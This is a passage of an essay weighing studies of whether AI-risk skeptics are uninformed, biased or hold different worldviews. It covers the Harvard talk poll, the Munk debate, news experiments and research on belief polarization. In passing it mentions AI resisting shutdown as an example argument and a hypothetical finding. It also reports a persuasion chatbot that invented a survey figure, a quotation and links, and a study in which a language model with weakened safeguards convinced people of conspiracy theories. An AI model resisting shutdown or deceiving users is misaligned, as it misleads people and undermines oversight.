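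### A book talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares had given the highest risk estimate of all Carlsmith's reviewers. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, interviewed him on stage, and they polled the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

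Soares made his case for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety, such as whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data and may understand human goals better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The audience therefore heard objections, but no speaker was there to argue that the risk is low.

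Poll respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

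| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

(The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.)

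Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise, comparing the hypothesis that people were more likely to move up than down with the hypothesis that both were equally likely. The ratio is very good evidence that estimates rose that evening, but it has no bearing on why they rose.

The newcomers may have learned something. An explanation of why a machine might resist shutdown, for example, gives a new reason to worry only to people who haven't heard it before. The unfamiliarity hypothesis predicts this pattern, which fits well with the finding that nobody with little exposure became less worried.

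Social pressure could produce the same pattern. The audience had just spent an hour with a speaker who thinks advanced AI threatens everyone's life, and people without a settled opinion are the most likely to give the answer that seems expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous polling reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. They also found that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that beliefs really changed. They may be right, but a good speaker who presents only one side can also leave people overconfident.

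Another possibility is that people who already knew the arguments may have taken them into account long ago, so hearing them again for an evening should have had little effect. Any such limit can't be due to their estimates already being near the top, since prior exposure didn't predict estimates before the event.

Part of the gradient may also arise because Kestin and Soares asked about prior exposure only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might say they had known "a little", when an hour earlier they would have said "a moderate amount". People whose minds had changed would then end up in the low-exposure group more often than they should.

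Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to interpret. If each change were equally likely to go either way, both would go in the observed direction a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more from the counterarguments, such as the one about language models, but they call the result tentative.

The similar starting points are a problem for the unfamiliarity hypothesis, because if learning the arguments raises people's estimates, those who had read a great deal should have arrived more worried than those who had read a little. By the end of the evening, people with less exposure gave higher estimates than people with more, apparently because of the hour with Soares. The effect of a first encounter may fade, or further reading may supply objections as well as arguments. A selection effect is at least as likely, because newcomers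 who attend a weekday evening talk about human extinction are probably more worried than most newcomers.

The audience was unusual in that 93% already agreed, before Soares spoke, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares note that only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey. The audience's median estimate of the risk was also ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though only the audience was told to assume that companies would be unimpeded. In a study of a representative online sample of Americans, covered in PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano concluded that extreme pessimism about AI is not the norm.

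The poll could hardly have detected a change of mind in a skeptic anyway, because someone who went from 0.1% to 4%, a fortyfold increase, would have ticked "under 5%" both times. The assumption that companies proceed unimpeded also removes one of the skeptics' main reasons for doubt, since many skeptics in the 2023 collaboration expected regulation and public reaction to contain the danger.

The study had no control group and excluded the 40 people who answered only the first poll, a group that would include anyone who was unimpressed and left early. Both authors were on stage, and one was promoting the book. These problems don't make the numbers wrong, but an independent team would have had less reason to favor one interpretation of them.

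### A debate with both sides on stage

A larger event three years earlier had given skeptics equal time. On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series, held a debate on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement, followed by short rebuttals, about 40 minutes of open discussion, and closing statements.

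Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, the organizers announced that support had fallen to 61%, then corrected the figure to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records the result as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

The second vote is unreliable. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so people voted later by email, and nobody has reported how many did. If 500 people replied, chance alone would typically shift the result by about two points, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Von Wendt also saw a show of hands in the video that looked almost like a tie, but only among the people seated behind the stage.

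A notice from Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but three points is the net change in the votes. The result would have been the same if 15% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 12% had switched the other way.

A yes-or-no vote is also a poor measure of how large people think a risk is. Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. A listener whose estimate fell from 30% to 3% might have voted for the motion both times, because even a 3% chance of extinction is a threat.

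Even so, the direction of the swing is a useful contrast with Harvard. One obvious difference is that two able skeptics spoke for themselves at the Munk debate. The audiences may also have differed in which arguments were new to them. Two thirds of the Munk audience already accepted the motion, so many of them had probably heard the case for danger before and learned more from the other side. One commenter on von Wendt's post already agreed with LeCun and Mitchell before the debate and thought they made the best points, but moved toward Bengio, mostly because the other two said nothing the commenter didn't already know. If people generally move toward whichever side tells them something new, any change in concern after an event depends heavily on what the audience had already heard.

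Von Wendt, who admitted to being heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had by far the stronger arguments. He also made the common charge that neither LeCun nor Mitchell seemed to know standard ideas such as instrumental goals. The commenter, who had watched the same debate, thought Tegmark kept attacking straw men and took von Wendt's post as a sign that LessWrong is an echo chamber.

### Experiments with headlines, articles and videos

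Unlike these events, randomized experiments can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the occasion itself. The largest so far is about news. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

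One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few lines of text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is equivalent to about one reader in four choosing an answer one step higher. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

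These results are good evidence that reading about the risk increases concern a little, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. But headlines mostly report that somebody is worried and hardly explain why. The rating is also an imperfect measure of belief in the danger. People rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and a skeptic could agree that AI might become capable of a catastrophe while thinking it very unlikely to cause one. Hoes and Gilardi recognized that the question mixed different things, and later asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be.

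The experiments were mainly meant to address a different dispute, over whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction even made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The effect was weaker in the third experiment, where it could have been due to chance. If the effect is real, it may have occurred partly because the headlines made AI seem more powerful or more sinister in general.

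Studies without a control group report larger effects. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes how Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory gave 500 American and Dutch adults an article or video about the danger. The items included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning and a video of Elon Musk with "LAST WARNING" in the title. The mean estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. In the group's follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, average concern on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by between 0.7 points, for a Fox News video, and 1.3 points, for items from CNBC and *Time*.

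Noah Wilson ran a pilot experiment in which people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. Asking people whether material has changed their minds is an even weaker test than asking them the same question before and after they see it, because the material and the question together make it obvious which answer the researcher hopes for.

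*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarizes an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read messages about AI catastrophe with different emotional appeals. All the messages raised people's sense of the risk compared with a control group. The frightening version raised it most, while a more hopeful one did most to raise support for regulation. If the messages were otherwise alike, some of the effect came from their tone, which isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

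Believing in a risk is also different from acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would mobilize them to demand action on AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to push for regulation, say existential risk did worst because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

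This applies a version of the bias hypothesis to the public. The message test doesn't check it, since people may have ranked extinction last because they think it unlikely or don't see what they could do about it. The claim that people dismiss messages about death also fits poorly with the experiments in which such messages made them slightly more worried.

### What happens when people see counterarguments

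In 2024, AI Impacts ran small polls that included counterarguments and a dummy argument. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace describes four rounds with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated it, and gave a new estimate.

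In the first round, each argument for danger had counterarguments listed under it. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Those who lowered their estimates often called the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and her collaborator, Nathan Young, removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points.

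Grace calls the polls small and scrappy. The first round had only about 40 people, and participants weren't randomly assigned to see the counterarguments, which appeared in some rounds and not in others. Still, the reversal is large enough to take seriously. The same case for danger seems to make newcomers more worried when it appears alone and less worried when it comes with counterarguments. One reader suggested printing a response after each counterargument, but added that this might just reverse the effect again, in which case the results would mostly depend on which side came last.

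Many participants evidently weren't judging the arguments closely. Some read that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, a dummy argument presented under the same heading as the ten real ones. The heading introduced each as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People rated the dummy the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant gave an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but lowered their risk estimate from 26% to zero. The content did make some difference, since the dummy argument raised estimates less than eight of the real arguments did.

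The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised Grace because worried people use it so often. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. The median participant had started at 11%, so a reader of the post suggested that the figure lowered people's estimates toward 5%. That could be mere anchoring, or it could be sensible, since anyone who thinks the risk is 11% and then hears that experts say 5% has a reason to worry less, even if the writer meant the figure to be alarming.

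The starting estimates matter more for the unfamiliarity hypothesis than the changes do. Before reading anything, these Americans gave a mean of 24%, and those in Georgiadis's study gave 13.5% for extinction alone. By the 1% standard, the typical newcomer isn't a skeptic. The estimates are uncertain, since people gave substantially lower answers when Grace offered buttons with ranges such as "under 1%", and few people who live ordinary lives can truly expect a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe. Still, they count against the hypothesis, as does the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the typical respondent who had hardly thought about the subject wasn't a skeptic either.

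### Why persuading newcomers reveals little about skeptics

Newcomers who become more worried after a talk or a video have heard the case for AI catastrophe without the replies to it. Their reaction doesn't show that a skeptic like Thorstad, who has studied the case and written several of the replies, is unfamiliar with it. Similarly, a juror who has heard only the prosecution will probably lean toward a guilty verdict, but this doesn't show that a judge who heard the whole trial and favors acquittal missed the prosecution's case.

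Newcomers are about equally likely to become more worried under either hypothesis about skeptics. If skeptics doubt the danger only because they haven't heard the arguments, newcomers should become more worried when they hear those arguments. If skeptics know the arguments and have good answers, newcomers should still become more worried, because they don't know the answers. Someone might put the chance of a rise in worry at 95% in the first case and 90% in the second, which gives a likelihood ratio barely above 1.

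Persuading newcomers does not show that an argument is sound. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) presents a chatbot that Samin and his colleagues built to convince people that AI could kill everyone. Users can rate how helpful an answer was, on a scale that ends with "completely changed my mind". The median of the first 24 ratings was 5 out of 10, but Samin worries that the few users who leave ratings may not be representative, and at least one of the zeros came from someone who already agreed.

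A commenter asked Samin whether his method depends on being right, or whether a chatbot could just as well persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that it does depend on being right, because the conversations are about valid arguments. But he keeps the bot's instructions private, partly because someone could adapt them to argue for anything. Another commenter found that the bot had invented a survey figure, a quotation, and links that didn't work.

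In the first experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 1,092 people discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model whose safeguards the researchers had weakened. The model could persuade undecided people to believe such theories. Afterwards, the researchers told those people that the model had deceived them, and had it correct its false claims in a second conversation. One-sided persuasion can evidently lead undecided people to false conclusions as well as true ones. Winning over newcomers is therefore poor evidence that the case for AI danger is true, though this doesn't show that the case is false.

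The same reasoning applies to people who worry about AI. Counterarguments lowered people's estimates in Grace's first round, and the Munk audience moved toward LeCun and Mitchell. Neither result shows that worried people have never heard the objections, and Bengio had certainly heard LeCun's.

An experiment would be more informative if it gave newcomers both sides at length, compared them with a control group, and asked their views again months later. Newcomers have no reputation or career in the field to protect, so it would be useful to know whether they ended up nearer the skeptics or the concerned. Most of the studies here measured opinions within minutes or hours. Otto says the project on articles and videos didn't test how long its effect lasted, and cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

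Researchers have already used parts of this design on other subjects. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports an experiment with 4,088 Americans on how conversations with six language models about 65 policy questions affect beliefs. The conversations shifted beliefs in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which ordinary people discuss a subject with balanced information before giving their opinions. Comparison groups let the researchers attribute the shifts to discussing the particular issue, rather than to thinking about it alone or to talking with a chatbot about anything. Researchers can't make that distinction with the Harvard study.

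*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the closest test on AI itself, a deliberative poll from October 2025. The lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado and compared their answers with those of control groups. The participants discussed Colorado's consumer AI law, which deals with algorithms that make decisions about people, so the poll doesn't show what a similar group would conclude about extinction after hearing both sides.

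## What the studies can and cannot show about bias

To show that skeptics are biased, a study has to find something that would be likely if they were biased and unlikely if they only started from different assumptions. No study of AI risk seems to have done so yet. Most studies have tested whether people change their minds when they hear the case for danger, which mainly tests unfamiliarity. The last column of the table shows which explanations each result helps to distinguish.

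| Study | Who took part | Argument they met | Both sides heard? | Understanding checked? | How far views moved | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | About 50 hours, on every kind of risk | Yes | No | AI extinction: superforecasters 0.5% to 0.38%, AI experts 6% to 3% | Unfamiliarity from the other two, weakly |
| 2023 collaboration | 11 skeptics, 11 concerned | Median of 80 hours for skeptics, 31 for the concerned | Yes | Partly, through summaries | AI catastrophe: skeptics 0.10% to 0.12%, concerned 25% to 20% | Unfamiliarity from the other two, moderately |
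| Reviews of Carlsmith's report | 12 invited reviewers, 21 superforecasters | One long report | Mainly the case for danger | Only in Carlsmith's replies | Unknown, since nobody recorded earlier views | Unfamiliarity from the other two, weakly |
| Gates's interviews | 97 AI researchers | 40 to 60 minutes | Mainly the case for danger | No | 51% reported a lasting effect of unknown size | Slightly favors unfamiliarity among first-time listeners |
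| Short readings for AI experts | 87 people from a survey of 111 | Under five minutes | No | Only self-rated knowledge | Too little to distinguish from chance | Almost nothing |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | A short summary, for some | No | Only self-rated thought | Not measured | Almost nothing, since worried people may read more |
| Harvard talk | 89 audience members | About an hour | One advocate, questioned by an interviewer | No | Mean of 50.5% to 56.9% | Almost nothing about skeptics |
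| Munk debate | A live audience | An evening | Yes | No | Support for the motion: 67% to 64% | Almost nothing about skeptics |
| Headline experiments | About 10,800 American and British adults | Five headlines | No | No | Up by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale | Almost nothing about skeptics |
| Polls on single arguments | About 570 Americans | One argument | In some rounds | No | Down with counterarguments, slightly up without | Almost nothing about skeptics |

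Only the researchers in the 2023 collaboration compared people's summaries of the other side's case with that side's own version. Field asked experts how well they knew certain terms, and Kestin and Soares asked their audience how much they had heard before, but people can misjudge how well they understand something.

Even the collaboration tested the two sides differently. Rosenberg and colleagues gave the skeptics a reading list on the danger, but do not describe giving the concerned group a matching list of skeptical writing. A skeptic could fairly complain that nobody has tested whether concerned people know the best arguments against their view.

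### What a lack of movement is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of skeptics barely changing their views after 80 hours of argument is 0.2 if unfamiliarity explains their doubt and 0.8 if either bias or a difference in worldview does. A result like the collaboration's would then be four times as likely under bias or worldview as under unfamiliarity. It would be evidence against unfamiliarity, but it wouldn't help distinguish bias from worldview, because it is equally likely under both.

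Two readers can both feel that this result proved them right. In the table, one reader is concerned about AI and initially suspected that skeptics were uninformed or biased. The other is a skeptic who thought from the start that the two sides had different worldviews.

| | Unfamiliarity | Bias | Worldview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned reader, before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Concerned reader, after | 27% | 55% | 18% |
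| Skeptical reader, before | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Skeptical reader, after | 6% | 12% | 82% |

After the study, the concerned reader thinks bias is the most likely explanation, and the skeptical reader is more confident that the explanation is worldview. Neither has made a mistake. But the concerned reader thought bias was three times as likely as worldview before the study and still does, so their confidence in bias rose only because the study ruled out one of the other explanations. Anyone who cites the study as evidence that skeptics are biased is relying on an opinion they already held.

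The same calculation applies to the concerned. The skeptics' arguments hardly moved them, since the news accounted for much of the fall in their estimates. They spent fewer hours on the project, so someone might put the chance of so little movement at 0.4 if they had never met good objections before, and at 0.8 if they had. That is 2 to 1 evidence against the idea that the concerned don't know the other side's arguments, but it doesn't help decide whether they are biased.

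A person's doubt can have several causes at once. Whether a way of thinking is a bias or a worldview also depends partly on who is right. The bias hypothesis covers habits of thought that don't reliably lead to true beliefs. Expecting the world to change slowly is a habit of thought, but whether it misleads people about AI is the question in dispute. Researchers don't have to settle that dispute to test whether a motive, such as money or loyalty, influences people's doubt, so motives are the more useful part of the hypothesis to study.

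### How the same evidence can push people apart

Under Bayes' rule, people multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio of new evidence to get their new odds. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* uses this rule to define bias. An unbiased person works out the likelihood ratio from criteria that help find the truth. Prior beliefs determine the ratio in confirmation bias, and political loyalties determine it in politically motivated reasoning.

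Outsiders see only a person's estimates before and after new evidence, so they usually can't tell whether the change was rational or biased. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, call this a key barrier to research on motivated reasoning. Someone who is very sure of a claim because they want it to be true responds to new evidence in much the same way as someone who is very sure because of good earlier evidence. To judge whether the change was rational, a researcher would also need to know how strong the new evidence really was.

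Rational people can even move their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is stronger.

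Jern and colleagues' main example is a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each group became surer of its own view, and many psychologists took this as proof of irrationality. Jern and colleagues show how this reaction could have been reasonable. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and 80% sure that most experts believe it doesn't. She also assumes that when the experts are wrong, their expectations distort their studies. So she has good reason to discount the study that contradicts her view, and with the probabilities in the paper's model, reading both studies should raise her confidence that the death penalty deters crime from 80% to about 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite views, should drop from 20% to about 12%.

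In this model, the belief that the other side's research is biased drives the two people apart. Such beliefs appear on both sides of the dispute over AI. A skeptic who thinks AI safety attracts people who are already worried will discount the field's papers, and a concerned reader who thinks industry researchers protect their employers will discount those researchers' papers. If both then read the same mixed evidence, each may reasonably become more confident in their original view. Accusations of bias may therefore help cause the stubbornness that people cite as evidence of bias.

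Jern and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which people read about a real nuclear plant breakdown that operators safely contained. Supporters of nuclear power became surer that it was safe, and opponents became surer that it was dangerous. A contained breakdown will reassure someone who expects breakdowns but trusts the safeguards, and alarm someone who thinks a safe plant shouldn't break down at all.

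The 2023 collaboration produced a similar split. Rosenberg and colleagues asked all 22 participants how they would change their estimates of AI catastrophe if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would raise them, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI. Others thought that AI useful enough to cause it would be a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Xander, on the concerned side, would find surviving such a year reassuring, because the AI behind the growth would have had an opportunity to kill everyone and not done so.

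A wish to protect one's own side probably doesn't explain this disagreement, because both groups were split over it. Of the eleven concerned participants, six would have become less worried and five more worried. They disagreed even more about how likely catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. One put the chance at 90% and another at 6%.

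Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of these experiments can't show that the people in them were irrational, not that those people were rational. The effect also doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. When they filled in the probabilities of three simple models at random, the beliefs of two perfectly rational people moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of cases.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a different explanation in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, so they find more flaws in it and more alternative explanations for it. A skeptic who spends a week looking for gaps in the argument for instrumental convergence and finds two real ones is right to take them into account. But someone who knows they have searched only one side for flaws should suspect that the other side has some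 too. The same applies to a concerned researcher who has spent years answering objections.

Neither account covers a more troubling kind of disagreement, in which people can predict how their own views will drift. A graduate choosing between a job at an AI company and a fellowship in AI safety may be fairly sure that the fellowship would make her more worried and the job wouldn't. On the usual Bayesian assumptions she can't rationally expect this, because she should already have adjusted her estimate for any change she can predict. The philosopher Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that most theories of rational polarization therefore miss a large part of what happens when people sort themselves into like-minded groups.

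Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable drift can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. He assumes that a rational update is one that people shouldn't expect to make their decisions worse, and proves that under this assumption predictable drift can be rational only if the evidence is ambiguous. Arguments about AI in 2100 are surely ambiguous in this sense. If he is right, neither the graduate's growing worry at the fellowship nor her calm at the company would show that she had reasoned badly.

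Begby argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that beliefs can polarize within and between groups without any individual being irrational, even though the resulting echo chambers are often bad for the group's collective reasoning. Both LessWrong and the small community of superforecasters could fit this description. To show that either group has gone wrong, a critic would do better to study whom its members listen to than to call them irrational.

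### Does more knowledge bring agreement?

Climate change is the best-known case of better-informed people disagreeing more. Dan Kahan, a Yale professor who studies how people judge risks, and other researchers have found that Americans who know more science and are better with numbers are more divided along party lines about its dangers. If disagreement came mainly from ignorance, the best-informed people on each side should disagree the least. Kahan's explanation is that able people use their abilities to defend the views of their group.

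He supported it with an experiment in which Americans took a short test of analytical thinking. He told some of them that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, and others that skeptics do. People on the left thought the test more valid when told that those who accept climate change score higher, and people on the right thought it more valid when told that skeptics do. The effect was strongest among those who had scored highest.

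Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, point out a problem with experiments like this. People's loyalties usually go together with their earlier beliefs about a subject. Someone who already thinks, for whatever reason, that climate skeptics are closed-minded has some reason to doubt a test that ranks them as the most open-minded. Similarly, a person whose bathroom scale shows that they lost 20 kilograms overnight will blame the scale because the reading is implausible, not out of vanity.

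To get around this, Tappin and colleagues used questions where they could calculate the right response. In the first of their two studies, 501 Americans judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true, half favorable to each party. After each judgment, they saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was right two times out of three. Someone who had given a statement a 20% chance and then saw "true" should have raised that to 33%. More analytical people came closer to the correct answer overall, and the researchers found little evidence that they strayed further from it than others did in the direction that suited their party.

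So knowledgeable people can be more divided, as on climate change, without being more biased. The same caution applies to Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, who knew far more about AI than the public yet disagreed enormously. Their disagreement looks a little like Kahan's pattern, but they weren't a representative sample. AI has also lacked the party loyalties that divide Americans on the climate, though Field writes that online debate about AI has begun to turn tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". If these identities harden, it will be worth checking whether the best-informed members of each camp move further apart.

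### The reply that no skeptic has truly engaged

People who believe in the unfamiliarity hypothesis can answer any study of this kind by saying that skeptics who still aren't worried after reading the case for danger for 80 hours haven't really engaged with it. If they accept only worry as evidence of engagement, then every engaged person is worried by definition, and no experiment can test the hypothesis.

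The steps in the case for AI catastrophe are probabilistic, and people can understand them all and still disagree about how likely each one is. Doubting the conclusion is therefore not enough to show that someone has misunderstood the argument. By contrast, someone who accepts the premises of a valid mathematical proof, follows every step and still rejects the theorem has almost certainly misunderstood something.

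A fair version of the reply has to define engagement without mentioning the conclusion. For example, a concerned person could make this prediction:

1. Skeptics spend 100 hours on material that leading concerned researchers have chosen.
2. They write a summary of the case for danger, including the answers to common objections.
3. Concerned judges read these summaries mixed with others by concerned people, without knowing who wrote which, and can't pick out the skeptics' better than chance.
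4. Six months later, the skeptics who passed have at least tripled their median estimate, while a similar group who did none of this hasn't.

The threshold could be higher or lower, as long as the concerned choose it beforehand. If the skeptics passed the third step and their estimates didn't change, the concerned would have to give up the claim that people like these were merely uninformed. If most skeptics failed the third step even after 100 hours, the reply would gain support, because the case would have proved harder to understand than it looks. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration might have had trouble with this step, since their summaries left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right.

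Skeptics can also make an untestable charge, such as that no clear thinker could study Thorstad's objections and remain worried. In a fair test, people concerned about AI catastrophe would spend 100 hours with skeptical work, and skeptical judges would grade their summaries. Many of the concerned might pass, since their side's summaries in the collaboration matched most of the skeptics' arguments. They might also remain just as worried, and skeptics could then no longer attribute that worry to narrow reading.

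### When should the origin of a belief count against it?

Even proof that a motive or an accident led someone to a belief wouldn't show how much less confident they should be. Philosophers often discuss this problem using G. A. Cohen's story about himself. As a student at Oxford, he came to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Students at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, and he realized that he probably would have too if he had studied there. The graduate who chose the safety fellowship is in the same position.

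In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White doubts that such discoveries have much force of their own. Every belief has causes, and a person can still have good arguments for a belief after learning how they came to hear those arguments. He thinks people should often worry instead about something else the discovery brings to their attention, such as the fact that equally able people disagree with them. The graduate already knew that many capable researchers at AI companies weren't worried. If she had properly taken their disagreement into account, learning why she sided with one group might change little.

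Katia Vavova allows more room for debunking. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), she argues that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of that belief, to think they are mistaken. She distinguishes this from requiring people to prove from neutral ground that they are right, a standard hardly any belief could meet.

Her condition helps to sort the charges of bias in the AI dispute. Yampolskiy's comparison with tobacco companies offers an independent reason to suspect bias, because anyone can check how industries have judged the dangers of their own products without first deciding whether AI is dangerous. It gives an executive with valuable stock a real reason to distrust their own calm, but hardly any to a superforecaster with no stake in AI. Some critics first conclude that skeptics are wrong and then look for the psychological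 flaw behind the error. Their reason for suspecting bias isn't independent, since someone who doubts the danger has no cause to think there is an error to explain.

People worried about AI catastrophe have careers and friendships at stake too. A safety researcher's salary depends on the danger being real, as Yampolskiy acknowledged in his own case. Concerned participants in the 2022 tournament also overestimated how many of their peers agreed with them, which is independent evidence of a mistake. Anyone whose estimate of the risk relies partly on the belief that most thoughtful people share it should lower that estimate, though people who rely on the technical arguments have less reason to do so.

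Differences in temperament are harder to use as evidence that either side is biased. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that their skeptics met deadlines and answered emails promptly, which suggested they might be more conscientious, and some early readers guessed that the concerned might be more open to new experiences. If both impressions are correct, conscientiousness may make the skeptics too quick to dismiss strange dangers, and openness may make the concerned too quick to believe in them. Unless we know which error is more common on questions like this one, these differences give neither side a reason to think it is mistaken.

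Showing that an estimate is biased also doesn't establish what the corrected estimate should be. If a skeptic discovers that wishful thinking pulled their estimate down to 0.1%, they should reassess the arguments. They may arrive at 0.3% or at 10%, but the discovery gives them no reason to adopt the 20% estimate of the person who accused them of bias.

### Experiments that could detect bias

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand describe the general problem in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Researchers usually look for bias in one of two ways. They describe the same method as having reached a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as Kahan did, or they attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. Both changes affect more than people's motives, because people also have reasonable opinions about which conclusions are plausible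 and which sources are reliable. An experiment that told skeptics an AI system had resisted shutdown would have the same flaw. Skeptics might doubt the finding because they dislike it, or because it doesn't fit what they know.

The most direct way to test for bias is to give everyone the same evidence and vary only what they want to believe. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, the political scientist Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that only such an experiment can work, and argues that nobody had yet done one cleanly.

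Little and Nunnari come close to showing bias by changing the order in which people learn things. A rational person should reach the same belief whatever order the facts come in. In one of their experiments, participants read four pieces of information about an American ballot proposition and then argued for or against it, on a side chosen at random. Some knew their side before they read the information, and others learned it only afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. Among those who knew from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone had the same information at the end, so knowing their side beforehand probably changed how they took it in.

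In a similar experiment, people only learned which party tended to support a proposition and didn't argue. The order made no difference. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning may be less common than people think, and that it arises mainly when people are arguing. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be worst among politicians and activists, who argue most.

This should worry people on both sides of the public debate about AI. It also suggests that the format of the 2023 collaboration could have caused some of the lack of movement in either group's views. Participants knew from the start which group they belonged to and spent eight weeks in discussion with the other. Moderators encouraged them to cooperate, but this may still have put them in the state of mind in which Little and Nunnari found bias.

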